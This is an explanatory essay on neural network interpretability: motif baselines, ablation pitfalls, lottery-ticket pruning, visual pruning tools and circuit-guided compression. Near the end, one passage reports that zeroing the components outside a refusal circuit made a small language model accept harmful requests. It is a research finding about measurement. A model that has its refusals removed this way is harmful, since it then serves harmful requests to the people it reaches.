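The counterpart of a connectome in an artificial network is its list of weights. Anyone who has the model has all the weights and can record every activation. A connectome, by contrast, leaves out much of what determines how a nerve cell responds. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, point out that neuroscientists had no technique for adding the missing details, such as the type of neurotransmitter at each connection.

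Experiments on artificial networks are also exactly repeatable. A researcher can remove an attention head, put it back and run the same prompt again with nothing else changed, whereas an animal may learn, tire or heal between trials.

A line in a connectome represents a physical connection that exists whether or not it is carrying a signal. An edge in an attribution graph represents the size of an effect on one prompt, summed over many paths, and it disappears when its source is inactive. The quotation-mark circuit in the sparse Python model is closer to a connectome because its lines are weights. The Visual Concept Connectome is less like one, despite its name, because its edges show how small changes to activations affect later concepts.

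### Counting small patterns

One way to compare such different networks is to look for motifs, small patterns of connections that occur more often than chance would explain. Take the feed-forward triangle, in which A connects to B, B connects to C, and A also connects directly to C. A researcher first counts the triangles in the real network, then makes many randomised copies by swapping the ends of connections. For example, A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. Each node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, by Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), gives the usual score:

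Z = (N_real − average of N_random) / standard deviation of N_random

If the real network has 40 triangles and its randomised copies average 25 with a standard deviation of 5, the Z-score is 3, and most researchers would call the triangle a motif.

The copies keep each node's number of connections because a node with many connections takes part in many triangles by chance. A cruder baseline that spread the connections evenly might average only 10 triangles, which would give the same network a Z of 6 if the standard deviation were unchanged.

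### Why a layered network needs a different baseline

The exclusive-or circuit has two inputs, two hidden units (h1 and h2), one output and six connections. It contains no feed-forward triangles, because no connection skips a layer. It contains two diamonds, a pattern in which one node feeds two others that both feed a fourth. Each input forms a diamond with the hidden units and the output.

The circuit is small enough that we can list every network in which each unit keeps its original numbers of incoming and outgoing connections and no unit connects to itself. There are seven, including the original.

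| What the baseline keeps | Possible networks | Average diamonds | Z for diamonds | Average triangles | Z for triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connections per unit | 7 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.57 | −1.2 |
| The same, and no loops | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| The same, and the layers | 1 | 2 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

An untrained network with these layers and all six connections has the same two diamonds, so their presence is not evidence that the network developed them to compute exclusive-or. They look like a motif under the first baseline because it does not keep the layers. A baseline that keeps the layers allows only one possible network, which has the same number of diamonds as the trained one.

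Zambra and colleagues looked for motifs in trained perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Their network had layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units. They trained it to classify artificial data with either a tree-like structure or four independent clusters, and tried three ways of setting the initial weights. Two four-unit patterns, one of them the diamond, had the highest Z-scores in every case. Both patterns are also common in the networks of proteins that pass signals inside cells, and Zambra and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of network may process information in similar ways.

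The evidence for this is weak. A fully connected network of this shape contains 62,500 diamonds before any training, and the same two patterns already stood out in the initial weights. Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that the layered structure alone might produce these patterns. They propose starting a network with mostly rare patterns and checking whether training replaces them with the common ones. Patterns of six units varied with the data and the initial weights, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected the task or noise from training.

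In a fully connected network, researchers also have to decide which weights are large enough to count as connections. Zambra and colleagues often set such thresholds by rule of thumb. In a ReLU network, a threshold makes the count partly arbitrary, because rescaling a unit can push a weight below the threshold without changing the outputs. If the exclusive-or diagram lost the line from h2 to the output in this way, it would also lose both diamonds.

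### Motifs that make a connectome shorter to describe

Searching for many patterns at once also produces false positives. There are 9,579 patterns of three to five connected nodes. If a researcher tested each at the 1% level on a network with no motifs, about 96 would pass by chance.

*Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, by Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), treats the search as a problem of description length. Suppose someone wants to write down a network in as few bits as possible. Defining a repeated pattern once and then marking each place where it occurs can save space, much as an abbreviation shortens a text. The total length is

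bits for the model + bits for the network, given the model

Identifying one of the 9,579 patterns takes about 13 bits, so a pattern that recurs only a few times may not save as many bits as it adds. The method looks for the set of patterns that gives the shortest total description and compares it with the best of four descriptions without motifs. For a single fixed baseline, the chance of saving K bits by accident is at most 2^(−K), or less than one in a thousand for 10 bits. Bénichou and colleagues note that this limit may not hold for baselines fitted to the network, such as those that keep each node's number of connections.

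They applied the method to connectomes of a roundworm, a ragworm, a sea squirt larva and several regions of fruit fly brains. All the connectomes had some non-random structure, and most contained motifs (small repeated patterns), which were typically densely connected. Several of the smaller connectomes showed no significant evidence of motifs. They may still contain some, since patterns repeat fewer times in a small network, and the method needs enough repetitions to offset the extra information required to describe a pattern. The results do show that a nervous system's wiring can be far from random without significant evidence of motifs.

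### Motifs in attribution graphs

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced Circuit-Motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney that counts motifs in attribution graphs. Kenney ran it on 99 graphs from Neuronpedia and compared each with 1,000 randomised versions. He describes the randomised versions as keeping each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges and allowing edges only from earlier layers to later ones. Feed-forward triangles were more common in all 99 graphs than in their randomised versions, with an average Z-score of 25.7.

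The randomised graphs seem to have contained backward edges, which casts doubt on their use as a baseline. Kenney reports that patterns with edges running both ways between two nodes were much rarer in the real graphs than in the randomised ones, with average Z-scores of about −15 to −17 for five such patterns. If edges in the randomised graphs could only run forwards, those patterns could not have occurred there either.

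Allowing backward edges in the random graphs would inflate the Z-score for feed-forward triangles. When three nodes are all connected, their edges can be directed in eight ways, of which six give a feed-forward triangle and two give a loop. If every edge has to run forwards, only one way remains, and it gives a feed-forward triangle. Suppose a graph has 1,000 such groups of nodes. Random directions would produce about 750 feed-forward triangles, with a standard deviation of about 14 if the groups were independent. The real graph would have 1,000, giving a Z-score of about 18 just because signals in a transformer flow one way.

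Even if a network has more triangles than a correct baseline predicts, many of them could arise because features in successive layers often carry the same signal forward. The per-layer graph of the Zagreb prompt, for example, contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. If all seven read and wrote the same direction in the residual stream, each would feed every later one, forming 35 feed-forward triangles that only preserve the word "Copenhagen".

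The type of transcoder also affects the count. Kenney compared graphs of the same model for 21 prompts. With per-layer transcoders, triangles had the highest score in every graph. With cross-layer transcoders, chains of three nodes narrowly scored highest in 13 of the 21. The overall profiles were very similar, but which motif scored highest depended partly on the transcoder rather than the model.

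### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording tested how much their methods could reveal by applying them to a processor that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers and games consoles. They used a simulation of all its 3,510 transistors and their connections.

Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Jonas and Kording drew those that affected a single game on a map of the chip, with a colour for each game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two digits, that one game needed at start-up and another did not. They are not specialised for any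 particular game, although the map makes them look as if they are.

Readers can make the same mistake with an ablation diagram of a language model. If removing an attention head ruins only one of three tasks, the head may carry out a general operation that the other two tasks don't require. Adding more tasks would help, but Jonas and Kording's suggestion is better. They suggest making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, so that each removal tests a narrower function. Researchers can do this fairly easily with a language model by using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, as they did for the name circuit.

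Labels based on activity had similar problems. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted had a direct role in setting that brightness. In a neural network, a label based on the inputs that activate a feature could be wrong for the same reason.

Jonas and Kording also drew arrows between five areas of the chip wherever activity in one area helped to predict later activity in another. The diagram correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits. But when the chip ran the game Pitfall, the diagram had no arrow from the accumulator to the registers, although that connection exists. Interventions on an artificial network give better evidence for an arrow than such predictions do, but an arrow may still be missing only because the chosen task didn't reveal the connection.

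Grouping transistors by their connections worked somewhat better. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomes* sorted the transistors around three of the chip's registers into types, some of which matched real functions, such as storing a state or inverting a signal. Jonas and Kording call the result superficially impressive, but it left them far from explaining how the processor works.

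Unlike brains and trained networks, the chip was designed by people. Almost half of its transistors are also individually indispensable, whereas GPT-2 can lose all its name-mover heads and still choose the right name. The experiment therefore can't show how often these methods fail on neural networks, but it does show that complete wiring and perfect recordings aren't enough for understanding. Jonas and Kording discuss a stricter standard, which is to describe a part so accurately that an artificial replacement would do its job. The curve detectors with hand-set weights come close to meeting it.

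### Sudden silence and permanent damage

Ablation in animals can also mislead because the rest of the brain reacts to the loss. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, by Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), compared temporary interventions with permanent damage to the same brain areas in rats and songbirds. In zebra finches, according to the summary in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), suddenly silencing one region disrupted singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to it recovered their song. The explanation is that sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that normally receive input from the silenced one.

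Something similar happens in the made-up network with the output ReLU(r + k − 1). It fails under zero ablation of k, although k is 1 on every test prompt. Changing the constant from −1 to 0 as well makes the network work perfectly without k. The output depended on the usual level of input from k, not on information from k about the names.

If zero ablation of a part destroys a behaviour but mean ablation doesn't, the caption of an ablation diagram should describe the part as supplying a constant input, and the diagram shouldn't show it passing on the answer.

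Recovery after permanent damage is also ambiguous. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, an animal that permanently loses either area has only temporary difficulty with these movements, but losing both causes lasting problems. The recovery after one loss shows that the remaining area can produce the movements without the other, but the lost area may still have contributed to them before the damage.

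The weights of a trained network stay fixed during an ordinary ablation test, so the test resembles sudden silencing of a brain region more than permanent damage. Retraining the network after removing a part would be closer to an animal's recovery. But if the retrained network performed well, that would show only that it can do the task without the part, perhaps by learning a new method. The original circuit might still have used the part.

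Compensation can also occur without learning. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that after researchers remove an attention head, later components partly make up for it, by an amount that varies between inputs. The backup name movers in GPT-2 are one example. A single ablation can therefore make a part look less important than it is, because other parts take over. It can also make a part look more important than it is, because removing it disturbs other parts.

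### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues use such cases to set out what a researcher has to establish before calling a circuit a mechanism. Finding information in a unit doesn't show that the network uses it. An ablation can show that the unit affects the behaviour, but not which operation it performs. Even when researchers know what every part does, they still have to find out how the parts depend on one another.

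Their best example of this last step comes from the mouse brain. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, cells in a region on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two sides might hold redundant copies, or each might need the other. Researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity pattern quickly returned afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. These results fit two partly redundant copies, each able to restore the other.

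An ablation diagram with two boxes and a score beside each could not show this arrangement. The diagram would also need the result of removing both parts together and a measurement of how changing one part affects the other. The same applies to possible backup components in a language model. The model can't restore a state over time within one forward pass, but a later layer may still rebuild information that an ablation removed from an earlier layer.

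Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or larger groups as a hypothesis, because a mechanism may look unstable at one level and stable at another. They cite evidence that individual sparse autoencoder features can change between training runs while the directions they cover as a group remain similar. The paper contains no new experiment showing that its principles lead to better explanations, but the principles clarify which claim a given diagram can support.

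### When shared structure is evidence

Some similarities between brains and artificial networks can be explained by the artificial network's architecture or training objective, without assuming shared computation. The transformer's architecture accounts for the absence of loops in an attribution graph and for many of its feed-forward triangles. Liu and colleagues penalised long connections during training, so the compact modules in their drawings result from that penalty, even if brains also limit the length of their wiring.

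Control networks can help rule out other explanations for a pattern shared by a trained network and a brain. If an untrained network with the same architecture has the pattern, learning didn't produce it. If networks trained on unrelated tasks have it, the pattern may be a general result of training. A pattern that appears only after training on the relevant task is better evidence that the network and the brain work in similar ways, though it may still reflect the data. A network trained on camera images and an animal's visual system might both develop edge detectors because the world contains edges, but combine them in quite different ways.

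The same wiring can also support different computations. If the weight from h2 to the output in the exclusive-or circuit were 1 instead of −2, the two diamonds would remain, but the output would be 3 when both inputs are on. What a wiring pattern does can also depend on timing. In a living cell, a feed-forward triangle can filter out brief signals. A turns on B slowly, and C responds only when A and B are both active, so a short burst from A ends before B becomes active. In a single forward pass, A has one value and no duration, so the same triangle can't filter out brief signals.

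Matching effects of interventions would be stronger evidence. Suppose a network and a brain region both seem to build long curves from shorter segments. If they use the same method, silencing the detectors for one orientation should impair responses to the same curves in both, spare responses to the same other shapes, and cause the same errors when part of a curve is missing. A network with the same layout but a different method should fail this test. Even if the effects matched, Hu and colleagues would treat the network's circuit as a source of hypotheses about the brain, which need support from experiments on brains or behaviour.

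## Uses in pruning, compression and training

Network pruning permanently removes weights or units, usually to make a network smaller or faster. In an ablation test, by contrast, researchers restore the removed part afterwards. The subnetwork left after pruning can be drawn, but it is meant to perform well, not to show how the original network worked.

### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In the exclusive-or network, removing the two smallest of the eight weights cuts out h3 and leaves only the circuit of h1 and h2. But this result depends on how the network is scaled. After the rescaling that turned h3's weights into 10 and 0.001, the two smallest are 0.001 and one of the five weights of size 1. The circuit needs all five to compute exclusive-or, so the pruned network fails.

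Researchers usually retrain a network after pruning to recover lost accuracy. Sparse networks trained from scratch tend to do worse than dense ones, but Frankle and Carbin found an exception, which they described in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights in each layer.
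4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Retrain with the removed weights fixed at zero, and repeat from step 3 to prune further.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) summarises Frankle and Carbin's results. Networks with 95% to 99.5% of their weights removed performed as well as the full network, and those with 50% to 90% removed often performed better. The same sparse networks trained poorly when given new random starting weights. Frankle and Carbin therefore compared a good combination of mask and starting weights to a winning lottery ticket.

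The share of weights removed is a poor guide to where pruning helps. In three small image networks, pruning only the convolutional layers raised accuracy and sped up learning, while pruning only the fully connected layers generally lowered accuracy and slowed learning. The fully connected layers held 99%, 89% and 35% of the three networks' weights. A diagram that draws every layer at the same size would hide how unevenly the weights are distributed.

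### Masks that work without training

Zhou and colleagues varied the procedure one step at a time, using a small network for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10 photographs. When they changed step 4, the exact starting values hardly mattered as long as each weight kept its original sign. The networks still trained well when every remaining weight in a layer started at the same size.

Fixing removed weights at zero generally worked better than fixing them at their starting values, except at high levels of pruning. The likely reason is that many weights with small final values had been shrinking during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction and acts as a form of training.

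Zhou and colleagues applied masks to networks with random, untrained weights. Masks that kept the weights whose values were largest after training, but reset them to their untrained values, reached nearly 40% accuracy on digits, where guessing gives about 10%. Better masks reached 86% on digits and 41% on CIFAR-10. The researchers call these masks supermasks. Because the weights in the masked network are untrained, all the information about digits comes from the choice of which weights to keep.

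Masks that look different can also be equally useful for retraining. Keeping the weights that grew most during training worked as well as keeping the largest ones, and sometimes better. If one weight shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5 during training and another grows from 0.1 to 0.4, the first ranks higher under magnitude pruning but the second ranks higher under the growth rule.

Nor does a mask that is good for retraining have to explain the original network's behaviour, because retraining can put a different computation on the same connections. For example, the exclusive-or network can lose h3 and relearn its task as

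h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

This version uses the same six connections as the original circuit, so its mask is identical. But h1 now detects whether only the first input is on, whereas it used to detect whether at least one was. Resetting the weights to their original starting values may make such a switch less likely, since Zhou and colleagues found that training has difficulty pushing weights across zero. Researchers still have to examine a retrained network's new weights to find out what it computes. Masks trained for explanation call for the same caution, because they can also create a computation.

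### Local connections in a pruned network

Pictures of the weights left after pruning can show what kind of wiring suits a task. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) tested whether pruning a fully connected network would produce the small windows through which convolutional networks read an image. Before pruning, every unit in the first hidden layer read from every pixel. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to sort about 1.3 million photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, into 1,000 classes.

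In each round, the researchers trained the network, removed the smallest 30% of the remaining weights in each layer and reset the rest to the values they had after the first 1,000 training steps. They chose that point because other researchers had found that it works better for complex tasks. Accuracy rose from under 9% to over 12% by the time they had removed 99% of the weights. That is poor for an image classifier, but they had deliberately used a simple network and left out the usual ways of improving it.

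Pellegrini and Biroli drew the mask of a hidden unit as a 32 by 32 image in which a pixel's red, green or blue value is on if the unit kept its connection to that colour. The 30 units with the most connections had compact masks. Some formed a single patch, others a pair of patches mirrored left to right, and many formed horizontal or vertical lines. When the researchers coloured the masks by weight, positive and negative stripes often ran side by side, as in the edge detectors of convolutional networks. Units ranked near the middle by number of connections, with 20 each, showed no such patterns.

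Thirty selected units aren't enough to show that connections are local across the whole network, so Pellegrini and Biroli counted every pair of pixels connected to the same unit and recorded the displacement from one pixel to the other. For example, if a unit is connected to columns 3, 4 and 20 of one row, it adds pairs that are 1, 16 and 17 pixels apart. They plotted the totals on a map with zero displacement at the centre, where local connections produce a bright spot.

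Some brightness at the centre is inevitable, because an image contains more close pairs of pixels than distant ones. In a 32 by 32 image, 992 pairs are one column apart in the same row, but only 512 are 16 columns apart. The map therefore needs a random baseline, and Pellegrini and Biroli report that randomly pruned layers gave very different maps with no local pattern. Each map has its own colour scale, so readers can compare the shapes of two bright areas but not their brightness.

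Two further experiments showed that the pattern depends on what the network can learn from the images, and not just on the images themselves. When the researchers trained on much smaller sets of images, pruning stopped improving accuracy, the masks lost their local structure, and the number of connections per unit looked the same as after random pruning. They then merged the 1,000 classes into ten, either by meaning, with groups such as "dog" and "device", or arbitrarily. The network reached over 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups and at most 13% on the arbitrary ones. Local masks appeared only for the meaningful groups, although both groupings used the same photographs.

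The result is not a complete convolutional network, because the pruning procedure cannot make units at different positions share the same weights. The closest it could come was to produce similar masks in several places, as it did here.

Here the pictures helped to describe the structure. A program could have measured the locality without them, for instance by averaging the distance between connected pixels, but only if someone had first thought to measure distance. A single average would also not have shown the lines, mirrored patches or colour patterns. The pictures didn't lead to a better network, though Pellegrini and Biroli suggest that the same method could reveal useful wiring for other kinds of data, such as sound.

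Pruning can also produce structure within convolutional layers. In *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, Paganini and Forde (2020) compared the connections left by different pruning procedures. Magnitude pruning removes weights one by one. When they combined it with resetting the remaining weights, the masks came to resemble those of structured pruning, which removes whole blocks such as channels. Removing whole blocks avoids the scattered zeros that slow AI chips down.

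### Choosing filters on a screen

Automatic pruning typically removes a fixed share of a network in every round. *CNNPruner* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is an interactive system that lets a person decide how much to remove and which parts. It prunes filters, the sets of kernels that each produce one channel.

A tree shows every pruned version of the network, with its size and accuracy. Other charts show how far accuracy fell after each round of pruning and how much retraining it took to recover. A bubble plot places each filter according to its sensitivity, an estimate of how much the network's error would change without it. The estimate multiplies the filter's output by a gradient, like the kernel scores of Hamblin and colleagues. Larger bubbles mark filters whose rank varies more when the system repeats the calculation. As the user drags a slider across the plot, the display shows what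 the network would lose.

In one case study, Li and colleagues pruned a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. They removed half of its 2,200 filters, saw accuracy fluctuate widely during retraining, and decided to remove only a quarter in the next round. They finished with 182 filters and an accuracy of 92.64%, compared with 92.76% at the start. This took 91 epochs, or passes through the training data. It took 110 epochs with an automatic strategy that removed half the filters each time and then made the same final adjustment to the filter count.

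This comparison favours adjusting the amount pruned in each round, but it doesn't show that a person needs to do this. A short program could also remove fewer filters whenever accuracy fluctuates widely, but Li and colleagues did not test one. They report only one result for each strategy.

Pictures played a larger part in another case study, on a network that sorts photographs into six kinds of scene. Its accuracy on buildings dropped sharply towards the end of the pruning. Li and colleagues looked at images that highlight what each filter picks out of a photograph. Two of the filters the system had selected for removal seemed to capture buildings clearly, while two it had kept looked noisy. They kept the first two and removed the other two instead, then ran the original and refined plans ten times each. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts of images that the pruned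 network newly got right or wrong.

| Average of ten runs | Original plan | Refined plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 85.18% | 85.30% |
| Accuracy on buildings | 81.46% | 86.17% |
| Change in correctly classified buildings | −23.0 | −2.4 |
| Change in correctly classified images of other scenes | +14.4 | −2.5 |

With the refined plan, the network classified about 21 more images of buildings correctly but about 17 fewer images of other scenes, so the plan is better mainly for someone who cares more about buildings. Li and colleagues had noticed that removing one of the filters this plan kept from being pruned seemed to help the network recognise mountains.

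This is the clearest case in which looking at pictures changed a pruning decision. However, the inspected photographs came from the test set, so the plan may have succeeded partly because it was fitted to those images. A program might also have made the same swap by calculating each filter's sensitivity on buildings alone. The only outside evaluation was interviews with two experts, who liked the system but did not compare it with such a program.

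In *ViNNPruner*, Schlegel, Schiegg and Keim (2022) displayed the pruning mask itself and extended the approach to other types of network. For a convolutional layer, each row is a channel, each square is a kernel, and removed weights appear in red. Beside the mask, the tool shows the channels' activations on a chosen image before and after pruning. The user can run an automatic pruning method, brush over further weights to remove them, or restore channels that turn out to matter.

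The display makes differences between pruning methods easy to see. In one layer of an image network, the red marks were spread fairly evenly after magnitude pruning. Look-ahead pruning, which also takes the neighbouring layers' weights into account, produced red bands, suggesting that whole channels were missing. Paganini and Forde found bands after repeated pruning with resets, but Schlegel and colleagues don't describe any resets, so the even pattern doesn't contradict that earlier finding.

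Schlegel and colleagues take the bands as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis. The support is weak because the display doesn't test whether a subnetwork can be retrained from its starting weights, which is what the hypothesis concerns. In another example, they removed entire channels from AlexNet without noticeably reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10. They did not measure whether people prune better with the system than an automatic method does alone.

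Neither of these studies separated the effect of the pictures from that of the scores. To do that, a study would need to give one group of users the scores alone and another group the scores with the pictures, then compare both groups' results with those of an automatic rule.

### Circuit scores as a guide to pruning

A language model's circuit could guide compression by showing which parts matter for a task, so that the rest can be removed. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using their software library, CircuitKIT. The library can draw circuits, but these tests did not use the drawings. A program ranked the model's components by score and applied a cut-off, so the results apply only to the scores.

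The pruning test removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP components of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, then measured the model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Before pruning, the accuracy was 75.5% and the perplexity was 11.

| Score used to choose what to remove | Type | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity |
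|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the model's error) | Conventional | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit (a trained mask) | Circuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | Control | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Weight size | Conventional | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | Conventional | 50.1% | about 13,000 |

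The best circuit method nearly matched the best conventional one. The circuit methods also differed greatly. CD-T, which tracks how relevant information passes through the model, did no better than random removal on accuracy. Half of 75.5% is about 38%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Accuracy on one task also overstates how well a pruned model works in general. The model pruned with IBCircuit kept nearly all its accuracy on BoolQ, but its perplexity rose fourteenfold. Even the lowest perplexity in the table is more than three times that of the original model, which is a reason to reject all nine as smaller general-purpose models.

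A circuit's faithfulness does not reliably predict how well it guides pruning. Seth and colleagues measured faithfulness by giving the components outside a circuit their activations from a contrasting prompt. Across ten scoring methods, the rank correlation between faithfulness and accuracy kept after pruning was −0.78, so methods that found more faithful circuits tended to prune worse. But this result comes from one model, one task and one run per method, and it is the most extreme in the group's wider audit of ten methods on two models and two tasks. Seth and colleagues report that the correlation changed sign between tasks. There is therefore no good evidence that greater faithfulness generally makes pruning worse.

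A likely reason for the mismatch is that pruning sets the missing activations to zero, while this faithfulness test replaces them with realistic values. This difference mattered in a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, where the researchers looked for a circuit that makes the model reject harmful requests. They scored the model by how strongly it preferred "No" to "Yes" when judging a request. The circuit kept 256 of 364 components and recovered 85% of the difference in score between harmful and harmless requests when the other 108 components had activations from harmless requests. When those 108 were set to zero instead, the score for harmful requests fell to −1.55, so the model now preferred "Yes".

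Removing everything outside this circuit reversed the refusals, even though the circuit scored 85%. Someone who saw a diagram of the circuit with that score might wrongly expect the refusals to remain intact.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Seth and colleagues stored most weights in 3 bits and used each scoring method to choose the 5% of components to keep at higher precision. Across nine methods and two models, faithfulness measured with a contrasting prompt did not significantly predict how much accuracy the model kept (correlation 0.23), but faithfulness under ablation did (correlation 0.73, p = 0.031). Seth and colleagues think ablation more closely resembles the damage quantisation does. The ablation correlation is tentative, because they compared only nine methods and tested more than one correlation.

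Circuit-based choices did not do significantly worse than treating all components alike, but this does not show that the circuits helped. The choice of components may matter less in quantisation than in pruning, because quantisation only makes a badly ranked component less precise, whereas pruning removes it completely.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, gave the clearest negative result. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 500 BoolQ questions, updating only the 30% of weights that each method ranked highest. They compared this with updating a random 30% and with updating every weight. Accuracy before training was 41.3%, measured with a different procedure from the one in the pruning test.

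| Method | Accuracy: chosen weights | Accuracy: random weights | Accuracy: all weights | Perplexity: chosen | Perplexity: random | Perplexity: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |
| Taylor | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 11.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |

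IBCircuit's three-point lead over random weights is nine of the 300 test questions. In the wider audit, chosen weights scored an average of 0.1 points lower than random ones across 16 combinations of method and model. Updating only some of the weights did protect the model's general ability to predict text, since perplexity stayed much closer to the original 11 than it did after full training. But updating a random 30% protected it about as well, so the benefit came from freezing 70% of the weights, regardless of which ones.
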